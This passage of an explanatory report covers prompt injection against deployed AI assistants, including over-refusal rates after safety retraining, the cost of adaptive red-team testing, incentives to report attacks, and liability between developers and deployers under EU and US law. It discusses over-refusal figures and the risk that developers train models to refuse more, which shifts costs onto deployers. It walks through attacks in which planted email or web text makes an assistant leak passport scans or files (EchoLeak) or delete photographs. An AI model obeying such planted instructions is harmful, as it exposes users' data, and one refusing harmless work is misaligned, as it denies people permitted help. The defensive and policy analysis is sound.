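*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that, across many models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more borderline but harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.836, where 1 is a perfect match). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. The models mostly refused harmless prompts on a few subjects. They refused 16.3% of those about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3%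 of those about illegal activities. A change that makes a model refuse more could therefore do serious harm to a museum's chatbot, which has to discuss history, and have no noticeable effect on a hotel's.

Refusals can also be concentrated within a subject. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks four times each on a model with 8 billion weights. The model refused 17.5% of the attempts, and it refused 9% of the prompts all four times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of refusal, fewer than 0.1% of the prompts would have been refused all four times. Asking again doesn't help users whose prompts are refused every time, and a deployer whose customers write that kind of prompt will see a refusal rate far above the average.

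The trade-off isn't inevitable. Anthropic reports very low rates for its 2026 models, on requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer:

| Model | Refused without a system prompt | Refused in Anthropic's chat product | Permitted security-related coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 99.82% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | Not reported |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 91.55% |
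| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 99.82% |

Fable 5 refused the fewest of these requests without a system prompt, yet it handled harmful requests slightly better than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did. A deployer can't simply adopt the developer's figure, because in the same table Opus 5 refused about five times as often in Anthropic's chat product as it did without a system prompt. The chat product adds its own system prompt and always uses extended thinking.

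Better training data can reduce needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the words and phrases that set off refusals, such as "drop" and "inject", which are also everyday terms for people who work with databases. It then built harmless examples around them. Training on these examples led to far fewer needless refusals than adding general-purpose examples did, and took fewer examples.

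Training against prompt injection can also make a model worse at ordinary work, as He and colleagues found. Suppose a model is retrained on an attack emailed to a travel company, and a clinic uses the new version to read referral letters. Many of these letters say something like "book a follow-up within 14 days". If the model treats that sentence as an attack and ignores it, some patients will miss appointments.

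#### Testing the new version again

Each deployer therefore has to test the new version on its own work before switching. Published scores are a poor substitute for this testing. *SSP-Bench* found that scores on XSTest, a well-known fixed set of questions that test for over-refusal, had only a weak negative correlation with scores on the new questions generated for *SSP-Bench*.

Replaying a few hundred old tasks is fairly cheap, but testing against an attacker who adapts is not. He et al. allowed up to 498 runs on each of 40 tasks, or up to 19,920 in total. At about 42,000 tokens per run, the average for their travel tasks, that is about 830 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the test would cost nearly $1,700, not counting the attacker's model or anyone's time. If 200 deployers each ran this test, they would spend over $330,000 in total. The developer could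 run it once and publish the results, but those results wouldn't cover each deployer's own tools and instructions.

### Why the victim may keep quiet

In this invented example, 200 deployers use the same model, and each loses $5,000 a year to one kind of attack. Retraining the model costs the developer $300,000 and prevents 40% of the losses. The developer can't start until a victim reports the attack, and preparing a usable record costs that victim $8,000.

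Retraining would save each deployer $2,000 a year. The deployer that was attacked would have to spend $8,000, so it does not report the attack, and neither does any other deployer in its position. Together, the deployers would save $400,000 in the first year, which is more than the total cost of $308,000.

| First year | All 200 switch | Half stay on pinned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $400,000 | $200,000 |
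| Cost of retraining | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of reporting | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Overall result | $92,000 gained | $108,000 lost |

Retraining pays for itself within a year only if at least 154 deployers switch to the retrained model. If 100 switch, it takes about 18 months, provided attackers don't find a way around the retraining first.

The gain is easily lost even if every deployer switches. It comes to $92,000, or $460 for each of 200 deployers, so it disappears if retesting and extra refusals cost the average deployer more than that. It also disappears if the new version arrives three months into the year, because nine months of protection is worth only $300,000. A developer can increase the gain by training against many attacks in one release, because deployers then have to retest only once.

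The example leaves out losses to the people whose data the attackers steal. If the attacks also cost each deployer's customers $3,000 a year, retraining would prevent another $1,200 of losses per deployer. The total saving would then be $320,000 even with half the deployers on pinned versions, which is more than retraining costs. However, neither the attacked deployer nor the developer has to consider customers' losses unless the law or their customers require it.

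Deployers also differ in size. With these figures, reporting is worthwhile only for a company that loses more than $20,000 a year to the attack. If large deployers do most of the reporting, the developer will learn mostly about attacks on them, and attacks on a small travel company may never reach the training set.

A company that makes a quick fix of its own has even less reason to tell the developer about an attack, although the fix is right for its customers. Suppose the travel company prevents 80% of its losses by restricting its assistant's permissions. Only $1,000 a year in losses remains, and retraining would save $400 of that.

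If all 200 deployers made the same fix, they would prevent $800,000 of losses, twice as much as retraining would. Retraining would then save only another $80,000, far less than it costs. Quickly warning every deployer could therefore be worth more than retraining, as long as their products can do without the permission. The warning can only go out after someone reports the attack.

### Getting more attacks reported

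A reward of just over $6,000 would make reporting worthwhile for the victim in the example. Divided among the 200 deployers, that is about $30 each, which the developer could add to its prices.

Contests obtain attacks for much less. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest that offered $171,800 in prizes and received more than 62,000 successful attacks, at less than $3 each. Dziemian and colleagues' contest offered $40,000 and received 8,648, at less than $5 each. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios and judging the entries, and many of the attacks were close copies of one another. Contestants also don't have to redact customer data or worry about embarrassment, so a prize that attracts them may not persuade a company to report an attack it has just suffered. Rewards also attract false reports, which the developer has to remove before training.

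Making reports cheaper to prepare would be even better than a reward, which only moves the $8,000 cost to someone else. If a report cost $1,500, the victim would come out $500 ahead without any reward. While the attacked conversation is still in its logs, the developer could let the customer flag it and give permission to train on that conversation alone. Software could replace the names and documents, though the customer would still have to check the redacted version.

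The company also has to believe that the developer will act on the report. If it thinks the chance of that is only one in four, its expected saving falls from $2,000 to $500, and even a report that costs $1,500 isn't worth making. A developer that replies promptly and in detail may therefore receive more reports without paying anyone.

A contract could commit the deployer to report successful attacks, and the developer to answer within a set time, warn other customers and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. But a deployer that must report every attack it finds has a reason not to look hard for them. It would help if the contract also limited what the developer may do with the record of an attack and protected the deployer from losing access for reporting a problem.

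If the law required every deployer to report successful attacks to whoever trains the model, none could save money by staying silent while its competitors paid for reporting. European data-protection law already generally requires a company that loses personal data to tell the authorities, but not to send the attack to the model's developer.

The law would also have to limit how much it requires deployers to report. If all 200 deployers in the example had to prepare a full record of the same attack, they would spend $1.6 million, more than the attack costs them in a year. If each sent a short notice instead, the developer could see how widespread the attack is, then ask a few of them for the full record and pay for the work.

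## Who is responsible when the deployer and the developer are different companies

The customer who lost her passport scan dealt only with the travel company. She has no contract with the model developer and may not know it exists. If she asks who is responsible, she could be asking whose choices let the attack succeed, who can prevent the next one, or who has to compensate her. The answers can differ. The travel company may have to compensate her even though it can't repair the model. Even if the developer owes her nothing, it may have good reason to retrain the model.

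### Three questions about one stolen scan

The attacker is to blame, but victims can rarely find the attacker. That leaves the developer and the travel company, and the theft depended on choices by both. The developer released a model that obeyed an instruction in a supplier's email. The travel company let that model open customers' passport scans and send them to strangers without anyone's approval. If either company had chosen differently, the scan would have stayed in the mailbox, so asking what would have prevented the theft doesn't show which company is more responsible.

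What each company knew is a more useful guide. If the developer had published how often attackers hijack its model and had recommended a confirmation step, the travel company took a risk it could have understood. If the developer had advertised the model as safe to use on a mailbox without supervision, more of the blame belongs to the developer. Responsibility can also shift over time. Once the developer has released a version that resists the email and told its customers why, a deployer that keeps its pinned version for another year is choosing to accept a risk it could reduce by upgrading.

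Whichever company was at fault, both can help prevent the next attack. The travel company can act sooner, but the developer can protect more people.

Compensation depends on law and contract. The law sometimes makes a company pay even if it did little wrong, because the victim can find that company and it can afford to pay.

### A weakness that may have no complete fix

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which affects all three answers. It compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something harmless, such as a name. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the programmer's command separate from the typed text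 so that the database never runs that text as a command.

A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, therefore thinks developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. He describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that some of the risk will always remain in a language model.

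He says one way to make attacks harder is to train models to prioritize instructions over data. He puts more emphasis on fixed rules outside the model that limit what it can do, because an attacker who gets through can do anything the model's tools allow. He suggests that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor fit for a language model.

This argument comes from a technical director's blog post and has no legal force. But it fits the test results so far, in which a persistent attacker usually succeeded on some tasks against even the best retrained models from academic teams.

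### Holding the developer responsible

The first argument for holding the developer responsible is that it controls the weights. It also knows the most about the weakness, because it runs the tests and may receive reports from many customers, while a deployer such as a travel company can't inspect the model it buys. And the developer chose to sell a model for reading email and operating tools, so it should expect customers to use it that way.

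The main objection to making the developer pay is that it doesn't control how much harm an attack does. The same weakness is nearly harmless in the law firm's contract reader but lets an attacker steal a passport from the travel company. A developer that had to pay for every theft would be covering losses made possible by permissions it didn't choose and often can't see. It could respond by charging more, refusing risky customers or forbidding some uses.

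A developer that is liable only for attacks could also train the model to refuse more. It would pay when the assistant forwards a passport but not when the clinic's tool ignores a referral letter, so an overcautious model would cost it the least. Deployers would bear the cost of the unnecessary refusals.

Given the NCSC's view, it is unreasonable to demand a model that never obeys a planted instruction, but the developer is still responsible for making such failures rarer. In June 2025, Willison rejected the similar excuse, which he often hears, that a 99% effective defence is still worth having because no security fix is perfect. He replied that parameterised queries, correctly applied, stop SQL injection completely, and that nobody could safely run databases on a 99% defence. If attackers sent 5,000 hostile emails to a developer's customers, a model that resisted 99% of them would still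 obey 50.

That figure supports making the developer pay, because the developer knowingly sells something that will fail. It also shows that an order to fix the model completely may be impossible to obey. A duty to take particular steps is more workable. It could require the developer to test each version against an adaptive attacker, publish the results, respond to reports, train on confirmed attacks and check that old attacks have not started working again. A court or regulator could then ask whether the developer took those steps, even though nobody can promise that they will stop the next attack.

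### Holding the deployer responsible

The travel company chose the task, the mailbox and the tools. Unlike the developer, it knew that the mailbox held passports and that strangers could write to it. It could also have prevented the theft without doing any machine learning research.

The NCSC's view strengthens this argument. If every current model can be confused, a company that builds on one should plan for it to obey the wrong person at some point. David C, citing an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, says that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The hotel supplier has no right to open the passport folder or send mail from the travel company's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it reads the supplier's email. It could still write a summary and a draft for the booking agent to check and send.

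David C also advises companies to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers often have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give an early warning. A deployer that follows this advice would also have the attack record, which can help the developer.

One reply is that thousands of deployers would each have to build the same protections, and many lack the staff to do it well. David C himself observes that even experienced web developers often misunderstand prompt injection. A small travel company that buys a model described as ready for office work may reasonably assume that someone has dealt with hostile emails. Putting all the responsibility on deployers would also give the developer less reason to retrain the model, even though retraining could protect all of them.

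A deployer that follows the rule can also lose much of what it paid for. An assistant that can't send anything after reading outside mail is little help to a company that wants it to answer routine emails overnight. The NCSC says some of these uses may not suit a language model. The travel company can accept the remaining risk for itself, but its customers never agreed to it, which is a good argument for making the deployer answer to them first.

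### Dividing duties by cost

A third position is that each duty should fall on the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, which lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose the travel company's assistant sends 20 messages with attachments each working day, 250 days a year, and a booking agent needs 15 seconds to check each one. The checks take about 21 hours a year and cost $625 at $30 an hour. If the attack would cost the company $5,000 a year without the check, and the check prevents $4,000 of that, the travel company should add it.

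If the recruitment firm faced the same losses but sent 2,000 attachments a day, the same check would cost $62,500 a year, and staff approving that many messages would soon stop reading them. A more resistant model or a stricter automatic rule would then be much better value. The cheapest precaution therefore depends on the product, and always blaming the same party will be wrong for some products.

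A contract that covers reports and warnings could also divide responsibility between the two companies. The developer would publish attack success rates and retrain when a weakness affects many products, and the deployer would limit permissions and move to a safer version within a reasonable time.

Critics can object that shared duties let each company blame the other. The developer also knows more about what retraining costs, while the deployer knows more about what a confirmation step costs, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Naming the duties beforehand helps with both problems, because each company then has specific duties it can fail to meet.

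As the NCSC's view implies, some attacks will succeed even if both companies take every worthwhile precaution. The cheapest-avoider rule is a way to decide who should have done more, so it doesn't settle who bears the loss when nobody should have. Without a separate rule on compensation, the customer will bear the loss.

The shared-duties position is the most convincing of the three as a guide to prevention. Compensation is easier to organise if the customer can claim from the company she dealt with, which can then try to recover part of the cost from its supplier.

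### A chatbot's mistake and an email attack

A customer can seek compensation from the deployer first, as the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) illustrates. A passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in his family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

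The passenger didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. But the case involved incorrect information, not an attack, and the tribunal didn't need to divide responsibility between a deployer and a model developer. Its decisions on small claims also don't bind other courts. The travel company's customer would have to argue that the company failed to protect her data, and the company, unlike Air Canada, could point to a criminal's part in the theft.

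EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is much closer to the email assistant. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with instructions meant for Copilot. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak information from their files.

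Microsoft deployed Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, said customers didn't need to do anything, and reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against them. The attack depended on several weaknesses around the model. A filter missed the planted instructions, a rule against outside links missed links written in one particular way, and the recipient's browser would fetch an image through an address that Microsoft trusted. Fixing one of these weaknesses could stop the attack without changing the model's weights.

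EchoLeak therefore supports the view that a deployer can often make the first repair, but Microsoft controls the whole product and has a large security team. The travel company could apply the same principle by blocking outgoing attachments, but it would struggle to find a flaw like this by itself. Repairing Copilot did not protect other products whose models might obey the same email.

### What the laws require

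None of the laws in the table specifically requires a developer to retrain a model. They differ in which attacks they cover and in what companies must report and repair.

| Law | Reporting | Repair | The passport theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, for high-risk systems and the most powerful models | High-risk systems that break the rules | Probably outside the main duties |
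| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws to authorities, and from December 2027 component flaws to their makers | From December 2027, flaws in products sold in the EU | Outside if the tool is only for the company's own staff |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | No direct order, but a missing update can lead to liability | A copied scan alone does not qualify |
| California's frontier-model law | Critical safety incidents, by developers | None | Outside |
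| New York's frontier-model law | Serious safety incidents, by developers | None | Outside |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control of a model that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish how they manage such risks.

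New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law was written to cover cases like a stolen passport, and neither requires the travel company to tell the developer anything.

#### The EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Act's own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The travel company built its assistant and uses it, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer of that system. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model.

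Most of the Act's security duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that summarises hotel emails probably isn't high-risk, but the recruitment firm's assistant could be if it ranks or filters candidates. Article 15 would then require it to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err and against attempts to corrupt its training data. A prompt injection fits the first description well, and a false attack report fits the second.

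If the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think the system breaks these rules, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider can choose the method. Removing the tool that sends attachments could be enough, even if the underlying model doesn't change.

Under Article 26, a company that uses another firm's high-risk system must also inform the provider and the authorities if the system presents a risk, and stop using it. The company must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A leak of applicants' personal data could count as such a breach, but this is debatable.

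This duty doesn't extend to reporting an attack to the model developer, the company that can retrain the model. The "provider" in Article 26 is the company behind the system. If the recruitment firm built its own assistant, it is that provider, so it would be reporting to itself and the authorities.

Article 25 partly closes the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could also set how the provider reports attacks and when the supplier responds. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish template terms for these agreements, but companies don't have to use them.

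The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. It then has to investigate and correct the problem. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company should therefore save the attack record and the model version before anyone tries a repair.

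These high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendments took effect on 27 July and delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028.

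High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The wording leaves unclear whether switching to a retrained model would count as such a change, so a deployer might avoid switching for fear of losing the exemption.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has duties even when no product built on it is high-risk. As Osborne Clarke explains, Article 53 requires the developer to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The developer could reasonably include attack success rates, though Article 53 doesn't mention them. Developers of models with open weights and a free licence are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

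The law presumes that a model belongs in that most powerful group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from attack and report serious incidents and possible corrections to the AI Office. One stolen passport would hardly count as a systemic risk, but a technique that opened thousands of companies' mailboxes might. The developer would first have to hear about the technique, and Article 55 doesn't require the travel company to report it to the developer.

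The July amendments also make the choice of regulator depend on whether the same company provides both the model and the system. If so, the AI Office generally supervises the system. When the travel company builds on another firm's model, a national authority usually supervises the assistant while the AI Office supervises the model. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The deployer may not have a similar way to get the developer's information.

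#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It comes closer than the AI Act to requiring what the travel example needs, because it deals directly with flaws in parts from another company.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. The travel company could send a warning within 24 hours, though it would need longer to write a proper attack record.

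Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the manufacturer of a finished product must report a flaw even when it came from someone else's component, unless nobody can exploit the flaw in that product. From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must also deal with the flaw and report it to the component's maintainer.

Huehn's *CRA for Manufacturers* divides this later duty into four parts: report the vulnerability, remedy it, share the remedy and use a machine-readable format. Sharing a remedy makes sense for ordinary code, where the manufacturer may have corrected a faulty line. A company that blocks outgoing attachments has no comparable fix to give the model developer, and the most useful thing it could share would be the attack record.

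The travel company's own assistant probably falls outside the Act, because the company built it for its staff and doesn't sell it. If a software firm sold the same assistant to travel companies as an installed program, the Act would probably apply to that firm. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to follow planted instructions seems to fit that definition.

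It is harder to tell whether the underlying model is a component. A downloaded model included in the program seems to be one, but this is less certain when the model runs on another company's computers and the program reaches it over the internet.

A second difficulty is that the duty to tell the component's maker may not cover every flaw. Sorena's *Vulnerability handling and disclosure*, a compliance guide and a weaker source than the law itself, describes draft guidance from March 2026 that applies the duty only if the flaw is in the component itself, not just in how the manufacturer combined it with other code. The two companies could disagree about where the flaw is. The software firm would blame the model for obeying the email, and the developer would blame the firm for connecting it to a passport folder. Both would be partly right, and a sensible rule would require the firm to report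 whenever the model's behaviour contributed to the attack.

Even then, the report is only a notification. The duty falls on the company that sends it, so whether the developer has to act depends on the developer's own obligations. A developer that sells its model as a product in the EU would also have to handle vulnerabilities, but it could do so with a filter or new instructions instead of retraining.

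#### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The Directive treats software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that its introductory text counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

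The travel company's customer probably still couldn't get compensation under the Directive for the theft alone. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The attacker copied her passport scan and left the original intact. She might have a claim if the theft caused her a recognised psychological illness, but ordinary distress and the nuisance of replacing a passport are not covered. The travel company can't claim for its own losses either, because only individuals can claim under the Directive.

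An attack that deleted a family's photographs would qualify. Suppose the travel company sells customers a holiday-planning app that can organise their photographs, and a planted instruction on a hotel's web page makes the app delete them. The travel company is liable as the app's manufacturer if the app is defective. The model developer may also be liable if the model is a defective component that made the app defective.

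If both companies are liable, the family could claim the whole amount from either one, and the companies would then divide it under national law. Neither company could reduce what it owed by blaming the attacker. If the technical evidence made the defect too hard to prove, a court could presume the defect existed once the family showed that it was likely. A court could also order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, probably including the attack record.

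The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the app's design. It could argue that a holiday planner has no need to delete photographs and that a confirmation step would have saved them. The travel company would reply that the model should never have obeyed the web page. The Directive doesn't settle which position on responsibility is right, but it protects the victim while the companies argue. Neither company could easily claim that the weakness was undiscoverable, because researchers have been publishing attacks of this kind for years.

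The Directive could also give developers a reason to retrain. Manufacturers normally escape liability for a defect that arose after they released a product, but they lose that defence if the defect comes from missing software updates that were necessary for safety and within their control. Prighter's *Recital 31*, which reproduces part of the Cyber Resilience Act's introduction, also links missing security updates to liability.

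A developer that ignored a confirmed attack for a year would therefore take a legal risk. But the victim might have to show that a retrained model was necessary even though a narrower permission would have stopped the attack. If the developer had released a resistant version and the travel company had kept using the older version it had pinned, the travel company would look more at fault for the missing update.

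Under the Directive, releasing a safer version of a model doesn't by itself make the older version defective. Without that rule, a developer's lawyers might have advised against retraining, because the new version could be treated as an admission that the old one was defective.

### Who finally pays

In Europe, the customer whose scan was stolen has a better claim under data-protection law, which the Directive leaves unchanged. She can claim from the travel company for financial loss and distress if it broke that law, for example by failing to secure her data. She could also claim from the developer, but because the developer is the travel company's processor, it is generally liable only if it broke its own duties as a processor or ignored the travel company's lawful instructions. The model's obeying a planted email does not clearly amount to either kind of breach by the developer.

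The travel company would then seek compensation under its contract with the developer, but would probably recover little. In the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, each company promised reasonable security for the data it held. That promise covers the company's own systems and doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text. Both companies also disclaimed most warranties about how the service would perform.

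The contracts also included indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain legal claims. The developers' indemnities mainly covered intellectual property claims, such as one that the model had copied someone's work. They did not offer general cover for a customer whose assistant obeyed an attacker. Customers took on responsibility for claims arising from some of their own uses of the service.

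The terms generally limited damages to about what the customer had paid over the previous year. If the travel company had paid $12,000 and the theft cost it $60,000 in legal fees, compensation and staff time, it would have to cover at least $48,000 itself, even if it proved the developer had broken the contract. A bank or an airline may be able to negotiate a higher limit, a deadline for answering reports or a promise to test specific attacks, but a small travel company usually has to accept the standard terms.

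The limit applies only between the two companies. The customer never agreed to it, so it doesn't reduce what the travel company owes her.
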